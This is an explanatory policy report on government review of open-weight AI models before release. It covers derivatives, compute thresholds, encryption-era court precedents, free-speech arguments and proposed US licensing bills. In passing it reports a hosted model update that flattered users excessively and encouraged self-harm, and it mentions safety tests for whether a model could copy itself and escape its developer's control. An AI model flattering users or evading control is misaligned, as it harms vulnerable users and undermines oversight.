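# Open-weight AI models and government review before release: what the rules ask of volunteer and community developers

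## Open weights, the people who publish them, and the kinds of review

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Large companies publish many of these models, and nonprofit laboratories, volunteer groups and individuals publish others. Far more people adapt models that someone else trained. In recent years, lawmakers and agencies in the United States, the European Union and China have adopted or proposed rules that apply before a model is released. Depending on the rule, a developer may have to disclose facts about the model, test it, file papers with an agency, or wait. The general term for all of this is pre-release review. It includes voluntary requests as well as legal duties, and it doesn't always require the developer to get permission.

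One common claim about such rules is that they would in effect ban open release, because a published model cannot meet conditions written for a model on a company's server. Another is that the rules would leave open release to a few large companies, because only those companies could pay for compliance. Whether either claim holds depends on what a rule requires, how large a model must be before the rule applies, and who counts as the model's developer.

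### What a download contains

A language model takes in text as numbers, multiplies them by its weights through many layers, and predicts the next token (a word or part of one). Training adjusts the weights over trillions of tokens to improve the model's predictions. The finished weights are saved as a file. For a model with 32 billion weights at two bytes each, that file is 64 gigabytes and fits on a cheap external drive. Anyone with the file, some free software and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

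Developers can release more or less than this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes a scale of access. The scale runs from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chatbots and programming interfaces, to downloadable weights. The most open releases also include the training code and data, with no limits on use. Most models that people call "open source" come with downloadable weights but not the rest. Meta's Llama models, for example, come without training code and under restrictive terms.

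The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a stricter test for AI. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few releases meet this test, and none of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe. According to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), the definition did not gain support and the meaning of "open source" in AI remains unresolved. A law that exempts "open-source" models could therefore exempt nearly all of the well-known downloadable models or nearly none, depending on which meaning its drafters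 intended.

The missing material also limits what later developers can do. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out that an organisation with only the weights can train a model further but cannot rebuild it on a different mix of data or with a different training objective. The organisation also cannot describe the original training data to a regulator if the original developer never disclosed it. Some laboratories, including the nonprofit institute Ai2 (2026), publish that data along with the weights.

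### Derivative models

A derivative model is a modified version of a model that somebody else trained. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means continuing the training briefly on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as legal drafting or text in a language the original handled badly. A developer can also train an adapter, which is a small set of weights added to the original ones, or quantise the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a cheaper machine.

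Merging combines the weights of two or more existing models, in the simplest case by averaging them. It requires little expertise. According to *Model Merging* (2026), people can do it on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, and merges made up roughly 30% of the models on one public leaderboard. Because merging involves no training run, the training compute of a merge is close to zero, however capable the resulting model is. This creates a problem for any law that classifies models by training compute.

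Developers also build new derivatives from existing ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces one base model from IBM through 146 descendants over five generations, many of them made by independent developers. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, were of models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. The most popular base is Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the first seven months of 2026, the number of Qwen derivatives grew by 180 to 210 a day, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *Hugging Face报告* that the total has since passed 170,000. If every derivative required a filing, an agency would receive about 200 filings a day for Qwen alone.

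### Who decentralised developers are

A decentralised developer is a volunteer group, loose network, small nonprofit or individual that makes or adapts models without a company's legal and compliance staff. Download statistics give a rough idea of these developers' influence. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025, while industry's share of development fell from around 70% to 37%. Much of the independent developers' work is quantising and adapting base models from large laboratories, so they decide a good deal of what people with ordinary hardware can run.

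About half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads, and the top 200 models take 49.6% of all downloads, so a rule that applied to every upload would mostly cover models that hardly anyone uses. "Unaffiliated" is a broader category than "volunteer", and the statistics sort accounts by type without recording whether the account holder has a lawyer. Hugging Face describes Unsloth, the third-largest source of derivatives, as a community account, but Unsloth also signed an industry letter alongside Amazon and IBM in July 2026.

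This account of what such developers usually lack rests more on reasoning than on surveys. In many legal systems, an unincorporated group has no legal existence apart from its members. It may be unable to sign a contract with an auditor, and a regulator may fine whichever member it can find. Without a lawyer, members have to work out for themselves whether a rule applies, which takes time and carries risk even when they correctly conclude that it doesn't. Without insurance, they pay for mistakes from their own savings. Few hobbyists can test whether a model would help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, because that takes specialists. Open models also bring in little income, accounting for 20% of usage by volume but 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* connects this gap with a shortage of resources for maintainers.

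These gaps vary from one developer to the next. A small nonprofit, for example, will normally have a legal entity and perhaps a lawyer. But every developer who publishes weights, including Meta and Alibaba, lacks control over users.

### Why publication cannot be undone

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares a hosted model with an open-weight one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI also published gpt-oss-120b as open weights, and people now download it more than three million times a month. If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version and a warning, but it could not have changed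 the copies already on other people's machines.

Governments face the same limit. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer cannot switch off a model that people have already downloaded.

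A company that hosts a model can watch how people use it, limit the rate of requests, cut off an abuser, update the safeguards and shut the service down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that a developer loses all of them over any copy that somebody downloads. Users can easily turn off filters that sit outside the model. Refusals trained into the weights last longer, but further fine-tuning can remove them, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have altered for that purpose. Users can also strip out any labelling of AI-generated content that is built into the weights, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

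Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter defending open release that Unsloth signed, concedes that developers cannot control weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that open models are still worth having because people defending against cyberattacks need them and outsiders can inspect them.

Sources disagree about how completely control is lost once weights are published. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that a government could still exert control through the sites where people download models, such as Hugging Face, and the big cloud companies where they run them. The argument is persuasive for the largest models, which need data-centre hardware that few people own, but much weaker for a 64-gigabyte file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that removing a model from the main platforms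 is a real barrier to casual misuse, but that a motivated person can still find a copy.

The two claims about open release depend mainly on when a duty applies. A company that runs a model on its own server can routinely monitor users, patch every copy and withdraw the model on request. No developer can do these things once people have downloaded the model, whatever its budget, so a law that required them would ban open release for large and small developers alike. Duties that apply before publication, such as testing or writing a report, are possible for any developer with enough money and staff, but the worry is that only large companies have both.

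Irreversibility is also the best argument for review, since no one can stop the model once it is published. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, opposes a ban on open weights but expects them to need a different safety regime from hosted models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends that developers test an open model as they would a closed one, then test it again assuming someone will remove its protections. It also discusses judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing models, tools and public information make possible. However, a long series of releases can add substantial risk even if each one adds only a little.

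A developer can also release a model in stages, first offering limited access through a server and publishing the weights later. Casper and colleagues note that this lets the developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before the weights are out. But the developer must run a server in the meantime, and a volunteer group may not have the money for that.

### Seven kinds of review

Rules that apply before release differ mainly in how much control they leave the developer over the decision to release. The table lists the kinds of rules in order, from most developer control to least.

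| Kind of review | What the developer has to do | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell an agency that the model exists or is coming | The developer |
| Published report | Describe capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments | The developer |
| Safety framework | Write, publish and follow a standing plan for severe risks | The developer, within the plan |
| Outside audit | Pay or admit an independent assessor | The developer, in practice with the auditor |
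| Waiting period | File, then hold the model back for a fixed time | The developer, on a date the law sets |
| Release licence | Apply, and publish only after approval | The government |
| Emergency order | Stop, delay or withdraw a model on command | The government, at any time |

The requirements that rank as heavier are not always harder for volunteers to meet. A notice takes an afternoon if someone can sign it. Many developers already publish something like a short report in the "model card" that accompanies an upload. A safety framework is harder for a volunteer group than its length suggests, because it commits an organisation to future conduct and the group may have dissolved by then. An audit needs a contract and a fee, so volunteers with no bank account might find it harder than a free 30-day wait, although the wait ranks as heavier. Waiting is still a burden, because a model held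 in a queue for three months may come out after others have overtaken it. According to Hugging Face's figures, attention to a new open model peaks almost at once and lasts about six weeks on average.

The emergency order comes last because it can arrive without warning and because nobody can fully obey it once the weights are out. A developer can delete its own upload but not the copies other people have downloaded. Laws often combine several of these kinds of review, or apply the lighter ones to small developers and the heavier ones to large developers.

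"Licence" has two meanings here. A release licence is a government's permission for a developer to release a model, while a copyright licence sets the terms on which the developer lets others use, change and share it. A group could offer its model on the most generous copyright terms and still need a release licence before uploading it. It is not settled whether weights need a copyright licence, and the Open Source Initiative's definition leaves open whether they may be "free by their nature". That definition also includes a freedom to share modified versions. If every modified version needed a release licence, users could exercise that freedom only with the government's consent.

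### Training compute and three test cases

Many laws decide which models they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, with lines at 10^25 or 10^26. Engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations that training takes per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the weight should change takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those weights count. The formula leaves out failed runs and the computing used to produce artificial training data, so a developer close to a legal threshold has to find out whether the law includes them.

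Three invented developers make it possible to compare the rules.

The volunteer group is unincorporated. It trains a model with 32 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.2 × 10^13), or about 2.3 × 10^24, operations. That is about 23% of the 10^25 threshold and 2.3% of the 10^26 threshold.

The nonprofit laboratory spends $120 million on a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take that many operations. The laboratory is a legal entity with paid staff, and it exceeds both thresholds, but it lacks the product revenue that pays for a compliance department at a large company.

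The fine-tuner is one person who adapts the nonprofit laboratory's model with 10^21 operations, about one part in 120,000 of the original training. If the laboratory spent its whole budget on computing, it got 10^18 operations per dollar. At that price, the volunteer group's run would cost about $2.3 million, most likely in donated machine time, and the fine-tuner's about $1,000. But the model the fine-tuner uploads took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total. A law that counts only the fine-tuner's own work would put this person far below every threshold, while a law that counts the model's whole history would give a $1,000 project the same duties as a $120 million one.

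## Earlier software rules that were changed to fit volunteers

In the 1990s, an American needed a government licence to post encryption software on a website. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Academics and hobbyists wrote much of this software, and two of them sued over the rule. In January 2000 the government dropped the licence requirement for published source code and accepted an e-mail instead. This is probably the nearest American precedent for a release licence on AI models, and lawyers on both sides of the current argument still cite it.

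### The licence to publish encryption code

The government worried that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use strong encryption to hide their communications from American intelligence. The State Department licensed encryption as a munition until late 1996, when President Clinton moved licensing of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department.

Export controls ordinarily restrict what crosses a border, which Cremean (2026) notes includes information and technology as well as goods. The encryption rules also defined "export" to include posting software anywhere on the internet that a foreigner could reach, unless the publisher took precautions to keep foreigners out. The same code could be printed in a book without a licence. The rules also withheld the exceptions that applied to other software if it was publicly available, came from basic research or was already available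 abroad.

The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) describes the procedure. Officials decided case by case whether publication was consistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the rules gave them no more specific standard. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. A rejected applicant could appeal within the department but could not go to court. The department had to answer the appeal "within a reasonable time".

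Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In June 1997 he asked the Commerce Department how it classified his material. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the department replied about three weeks later that four of his five programs fell under the export controls. He could send the first chapter of his textbook abroad on paper but would need a licence to send an electronic copy containing the controlled code.

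### Bernstein and Junger in court

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the source code, a paper about the method or instructions in plain English. He sued in February 1995, and the department later dropped its claim that the paper needed a licence. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one in his favour.

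The panel treated the licence as a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. The judges had first found that source code was expression because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code was different because it could run a machine. The panel replied that expression can have some practical function and still be protected.

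The panel then found that the licensing standard was so loose that an official could refuse anybody, and that people were already censoring themselves to stay on good terms with the licensing office. It also applied three safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Any restraint must last only a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review it quickly, and the censor, not the speaker, must go to court and prove the case for suppression. The encryption rules failed the first two, and the panel saw no need to rule on the third, whose scope judges still disputed.

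In September 1999 the full court voted to rehear the case, and the Ninth Circuit's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion in Bernstein's favor. The government changed the rules before the rehearing took place. According to the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court sent the case back in 2000, Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, and in 2003 the trial judge ruled that he lacked standing to sue. Some later accounts say instead that the government settled with him.

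The ruling that still stands came in Junger's case in April 2000, when the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It also held that a program's practical function matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. The court pointed to intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a restriction serve an important interest and that the government show that the harms are real and that the rule will reduce them directly and materially. The judges did not apply the test. They returned the case to the trial court because the rules had changed, so neither appeal decided whether the government could require a notice.

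### An e-mail instead of a licence

The new rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect on January 14, 2000, and mentioned open-source development as one of its reasons. Anyone could publish encryption source code without review if nobody had to pay a royalty to sell products built with it. By the time of publication, the author had to e-mail the agency a copy of the code or its internet address. The agency estimated that this notice would take five minutes.

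Several details made this workable for a person with no lawyer. The duty applied only to the first export, and people who later used the code owed no notice. Authors did not have to screen downloads. Posting code publicly did not count as knowing that a prohibited person would download it, which mattered because embargoes on countries such as Iran and North Korea stayed in force. Companies that sold closed encryption products had heavier duties. They still had to submit many of these products for classification and generally wait 30 days before exporting them to non-government customers.

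The remaining notice requirement now covers less code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which took over the older agency's work, now treats publicly available encryption source code as outside the export rules, provided that the author sends an e-mail if the code uses "non-standard cryptography". The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* dates this change to 2021 and defines the term to cover proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has adopted. A volunteer who publishes an implementation of a well-known public algorithm therefore doesn't need to send the e-mail, but one who invents an algorithm and hasn't published it elsewhere should.

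Weights are more like object code, the machine-readable form of a program, than like source code, and the agency exempted object code as well as source code. Visual Compliance's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* gives the agency's reasoning that no rule stopped people from making the software public and that any user could download it once it was public. But one important class of object code was exempt only if the matching source code also met the conditions for open publication. A similar rule for AI might exempt weights only if the developer also published the training code and data. Ai2's models might qualify, but most well-known open-weight models would not.

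A notice modelled on the 2000 rule would take the three invented developers almost no effort. The volunteer group and the nonprofit laboratory would each send one e-mail. The fine-tuner would send one, or perhaps none if the rule treated a derivative as later use of a model that the laboratory had already reported. If the roughly 200 people who publish a new Qwen derivative each day all had to send a notice, and each took five minutes, they would spend about 17 hours a day in total. The burden would fall on the agency, which would have to decide how to use the messages.

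### Whether model weights are speech

Bernstein and Junger won protection for source code, which people write and read. Nobody writes weights by hand or can read a file of 32 billion numbers. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, bases his case against protection on this difference. He argues that weights serve mainly as instructions to a machine, and that even a skilled engineer cannot tell what they do without running the model or analysing it by computer. He also points out that the Bernstein panel expressly declined to rule on object code.

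He also thinks the slogan "code is speech" goes further than the courts did. He cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand it to somebody. If that made the padlock speech, everything would be speech. Courts have also let the government restrict code that they accept as expressive. In 2001 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld a ban on distributing a program that broke DVD copy protection, because the ban targeted what the program did.

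Another essay, Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, applies the same reasoning to safety rules, in response to a 2024 California bill. It argues that a law restricting weights because they enable a dangerous capability does not target any message, and that a court would probably uphold it under intermediate scrutiny. It adds that a law would likely fail if officials rejected every safety certificate unread, or set standards they knew no developer could meet. *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) similarly argues that a chatbot's answer expresses neither its maker's thoughts nor its user's, although the First Amendment gives some weaker protection to tools that people use for speaking.

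The opposing side relies on different rights. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) cites the public's right to receive information and the editorial choices that developers make in training. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models are themselves "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they contain, so restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test courts apply. Its author admits that this is contestable and does not think it puts AI beyond regulation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns as the old limits on encryption.

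Rozenshtein has the better argument on the narrow question of whether a weight file communicates anything to a reader. The argument from listeners' rights is harder to dismiss. He concedes that restricting weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would. He answers that most people use AI through a company's server and don't need the weights. But the people most affected by a limit on open release are those who want to fine-tune, merge or study a model in ways the company doesn't offer, and server access doesn't help them.

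The evidence in a future case could also matter a great deal. The Bernstein panel had many declarations from cryptographers about how they used source code, and the government offered nothing to rebut them. The panel had no evidence about expressive uses of object code. Researchers who exchange weights to examine how models work could give a court a fuller record. Rozenshtein anticipates a version of this argument, that weights are a kind of scientific data, and answers that people mainly use them to run models.

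### A release licence as a prior restraint

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that nobody knows how courts will classify weights, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible drafting advice, because a statute without those protections could be struck down years later if a court decided that weights were speech. The protections are worth having even if a court decides they are not.

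The encryption cases suggest three such safeguards. The law would define the grounds for refusal, such as a measured ability to help make biological weapons, rather than let officials judge the national interest at large. It would set a short deadline for a decision and allow no open-ended referral to somebody else. A refused developer could also get a prompt court hearing, where the government would have to justify the refusal with evidence of danger. This last safeguard matters to volunteers because a group that cannot afford a testing laboratory cannot easily prove that its model is safe.

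Even with all of these protections, volunteers would still have to apply for a licence and wait. The safeguards would limit arbitrary refusals but would not cover the cost of any tests that an application might need.

If a court found weights expressive, the government could also try to justify a restraint on national security grounds. The Ninth Circuit panel quoted a severe standard, under which publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. The government did not claim that Snuffle met this standard. Releasing a model that gave an amateur effective help with a pandemic virus might meet it, but a forecast that some user could one day misuse a general-purpose model probably would not.

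The government could defend the rule more easily under intermediate scrutiny, but it would still have to show that the rule reduced the harm. Requiring a licence for the nonprofit laboratory's model, which exceeds the 10^26 threshold, looks defensible if officials can identify a capability that no downloadable model already has. Under the marginal-risk argument, it is harder to see how refusing a licence for the volunteer group's much smaller model would reduce any harm if people could already download stronger Chinese models.

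Developers who publish a research paper and training code with their weights also have a stronger legal position. The paper is clearly speech, and the training code is source code like the code Junger wanted to post. A licence requirement for the whole release would therefore restrain protected speech even if the weights alone were unprotected.

Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Litigation still protects small developers poorly. Anyone entitled to challenge a licensing scheme as a whole can sue without first applying for a licence, but Bernstein's case took eight years and a team of lawyers, and it ended without a binding ruling in his favour. Other programmers benefited instead from the agency's new rule, which it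 issued while both appeals were pending.

### Export controls on weights

The Commerce Department has so far kept published weights outside its AI controls. In January 2025 it issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but the rule did not cover published weights. The nonprofit laboratory would have needed a licence to send its model privately to a partner in many countries, but not to publish it worldwide. *The Open Weight Paradox* compares this to restricting access to a factory while the blueprints are online. It explains the exclusion by saying that nobody can meaningfully control weights after publication and that the free-speech cases are an obstacle to restricting them. In May 2025 the department announced it was withdrawing the rule, before most of its requirements took effect.

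The exemption for published weights did not cover unfinished weights that collaborators pass to one another before release. This matters to groups working across borders, because export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. The volunteer group's model falls far below the 2025 rule's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the rule would not have applied to it, but a lower threshold could make the group's normal way of working illegal.

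The government can also apply export controls to a single company without issuing a general rule, as the Commerce Department did in its June 2026 order to Anthropic. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether letting someone use a hosted model is an "export" and notes that export law exempts software that is already widely disseminated. Courts had little time to consider the matter. According to Corgea's *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, the department lifted the controls after about three weeks, although one of the two models returned only to some of its users.

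Controls on published weights would have to work differently. As the subtitle of Khawam's essay puts it, controls can still work "but only at the right chokepoints". One such chokepoint is the moment before publication. The government could define uploading weights as an export and withdraw the exception for public software, which is how it controlled encryption in the 1990s. In practice, that would be a release licence, with all the constitutional problems described above. If it had no size threshold, the fine-tuner would need permission for a $1,000 project.

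After publication, the government can control only what users cannot copy as easily as a file, such as advanced chips, rented data-centre capacity and technical help from the developer. Controls on these might slow a foreign company that wanted to run a very large model for millions of customers, but not someone running a smaller one at home.

Requiring developers to check who downloads a model would be worse for open release than either approach. The requirement would ban anonymous downloads, and only organisations with staff could run the checks. An article in Just Security warns that such know-your-customer checks would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. The 2000 encryption rule explicitly exempted authors from this duty.

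Officials still turn to export law. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that in 2026 some members of the administration suggested using it against Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged copying of American ones. Export law mainly governs what leaves the United States, so it is poorly suited to restricting files that arrive from abroad. The article opposes both banning open models and exempting them from duties to reduce risk.

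### Stewards and operating systems

Two recent laws outside encryption were also first designed for companies and then changed to accommodate volunteers. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) discusses both.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for makers of software and connected devices. It largely excludes free and open-source software that people supply outside commercial activity. The Act also creates a category between hobbyist and manufacturer, the "open-source software steward", which is an organisation such as a foundation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents, but authorities cannot fine it for breaking the Act. Only a legal entity can be a steward, so the volunteer group could not be one.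 If the group charged nothing and sold nothing, it would most likely fall outside the Act. The nonprofit laboratory comes closest to being a steward.

California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires the provider of an operating system to ask for a user's age or birth date at account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but many versions of Linux, the open-source operating system, are made by volunteers and have no central accounts. The wording also seemed to cover people who had only contributed a piece of code. After open-source groups protested, legislators revised the law in 2026 through AB 1856. The bill excludes from the definition of "operating system provider" anyone who distributes the software under a copyright licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. It also makes clear that the duties do not apply to mere components.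 Colorado adopted a similar approach.

The European exemption depends on what an organisation does and whether it trades, while the Californian one depends on the copyright licence. If a legislature applied the Californian test to AI, Alibaba and the fine-tuner would both qualify for any model they released on free terms. The European approach could separate the two, but it would require a reliable way to decide when a nonprofit's work had become commercial.

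### What carries over to AI models

Slater argues that duties should follow what a developer knows and controls, but he does not conclude that open projects should be exempt from regulation. Applied to AI, this means that a publisher should not have to monitor strangers' computers or recall copies. It also suggests that someone who fine-tunes a model should be asked to describe the examples used in the new training, which they could do in a page, but not to answer for the laboratory's original data, which they know little about.

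AI developers could easily file a notice like the one for encryption software, but it would do little for safety. The encryption notice took five minutes because the agency did not expect the author to find anything out. An AI developer who reported only a web address would not tell the government what the model could do. If the notice had to include test results for biological or cyberattack capabilities, it would take longer, and a volunteer group might be unable to send it.

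The exemptions for volunteers also worked partly because governments could still achieve their aims by regulating companies. When California leaves out Linux, Apple and Microsoft still send age signals for most phones and laptops. When Europe leaves out a hobbyist's code library, a company that builds a commercial product with it must still secure the product. An exempt AI model may reach users with no such company involved. A user can download a model that can help someone make a weapon, remove its refusals and run it at home. Only the model's developers are in a position to test it beforehand.

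How often this happens is disputed. Slater cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that a model's safety depends partly on how people deploy it. Their argument is persuasive for a model that screens job applicants or gives medical advice, where a regulator can put the duties on the employer or the clinic. It is much less persuasive for the few capabilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands. Encryption software never raised this problem in the same form, because it could hide a plot from the police but did not give the plotters expertise.

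These differences support lighter duties more clearly for the volunteer group and the fine-tuner than for the nonprofit laboratory. The group's model is unlikely to add much to what people can already download, but the laboratory's model might, and a regulator can't judge that risk from the laboratory's nonprofit status.

Volunteers also had help in getting the earlier rules changed. Bernstein had lawyers, and open-source organisations had people who could read the Californian bill and explain to legislators why Linux could not comply. Small projects seldom have that expertise, and legislators keep introducing bills, a problem Slater calls a capacity gap.

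## Proposals for a federal licence in the United States, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the United States Senate to create a licence for releasing powerful AI models. The government had dropped an earlier licence, for publishing encryption code, 23 years before, while two academics were suing over it. Over the two and a half years after Altman's request, senators and an advocacy group turned his idea into draft laws, three of which dealt directly with developers who publish their models' weights.

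### Altman's proposal and the senators' framework

According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman wanted a new agency to license any AI project "above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to revoke the licence. A model would have to pass safety tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would audit the results.

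Altman thought a threshold based on training compute would be easier to write, but he preferred one based on a model's capabilities. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. He did not want to stop the open-source community, individual researchers or startups, whose less capable models would not need a licence. He did not propose a deadline for decisions, an appeal, or a rule for publishing the weights of a model above the threshold.

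A capability threshold would exempt harmless models of any size. But a developer would need specialist tests to find out whether a model exceeds the threshold, whereas anyone can work out its training compute.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified beside Altman, wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before anyone introduced a product to a hundred million people. Someone who uploads weights cannot predict or count the users, whereas a company can estimate how many customers it will have. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies, though she conceded that some tools might need a licence.

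Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, announced a framework for legislation on September 8, 2023. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The framework, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", with GPT-4 as the example, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, they would have to register information about their models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants. The framework sets no compute threshold or deadline, provides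 no appeal, and does not mention open weights.

The framework could still have affected open release. If the oversight body had used GPT-4's abilities as the threshold, the licence would have covered smaller models each year as training methods improved, and a volunteer group could have come to need one without training a larger model. The framework also called for controls on exporting advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries, which could have stopped even a licensed developer from publishing its weights online.

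### The case for a licence

Anderljung and colleagues (2023) made the fullest early argument for this kind of regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The co-authors included academics, policy researchers and employees of OpenAI and other AI companies. They argued that the most capable models create three problems for a regulator. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and sometimes go unnoticed until after release. Developers cannot reliably prevent people from misusing a model once it is available. Abilities also spread quickly, because people steal, imitate or openly publish models.

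If all three points are right, punishing a developer after a disaster is too late, and the government needs to know about a model beforehand. The paper therefore called for safety standards, registration and reporting to show officials what companies are building, and a way to enforce the standards. It discussed licensing as one means of enforcement, alongside giving a supervisory agency the power to penalise violations.

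The proposed standards included a risk assessment before deployment, outside scrutiny of the model, a release decision based on the results, and monitoring afterwards. A developer of open weights can do all of this except act on the findings from monitoring, so an honest assessment before release matters more for an open model than for a hosted one.

### The Center for AI Policy's two model bills

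In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a complete bill for congressional offices to borrow from. *Model Legislation* (2024), the group's page for the bill, lists permits, monitoring of AI hardware, changes to liability law and emergency powers among its main policies. *RTFB*, a section-by-section reading by the blogger thezvi, describes how the permits would work.

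A model whose final training run used fewer than 10^24 operations would start in the lowest tier, with no restrictions. Above that threshold, a developer would have to register its training plan in advance, including the model's purpose, the maximum compute and the location of the computers. The developer would then have to test the model every month, and stop training and report to the agency if it scored 80% on any of several benchmarks. For a model near the frontier of AI development, or one with a capability that could pose a major security risk, the developer would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment, and new permits after any substantial change to the model.

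Three randomly chosen officials would score each application within 60 days. A refused applicant could go to an appeals board and then to court. Open-source applicants would pay no fee, and developers of some specialised systems, such as weather forecasting tools, could use a form shorter than two pages.

The volunteer group's model took about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, so this bill would have required the group to register and run monthly tests. The nonprofit laboratory would probably have needed all four permits. Each permit to possess weights would have covered only one holder and one set of weights so, read literally, the bill would also have required a permit for everyone who downloaded the laboratory's model.

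The bill told officials to decide each case on all the criteria, weighing the difficulty of withdrawing an open model against the benefits of collaborative and transparent development, so it did not ban open weights outright. But several criteria described things that no publisher of weights can do, such as tracing users, preventing dangerous modifications and shutting the model down. thezvi, who supports strict regulation, counts five of eight criteria that an open model would fail completely. *RTFB* concludes that open weights above the high-risk line would have to be illegal for the law to make sense. For those models, the claim that a licence amounts to a ban looks correct.

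The Center for AI Policy (2025) revised the bill a year later. The new version exempted developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and required larger ones to get an independent audit before the government would issue a deployment permit. The volunteer group, the nonprofit laboratory and the fine-tuner would all have been exempt. The laboratory could have trained its $120 million model eight times without reaching the limit. The exemption removes almost all the burden on small developers, but it also means a cheap model with a dangerous capability can be released without review.

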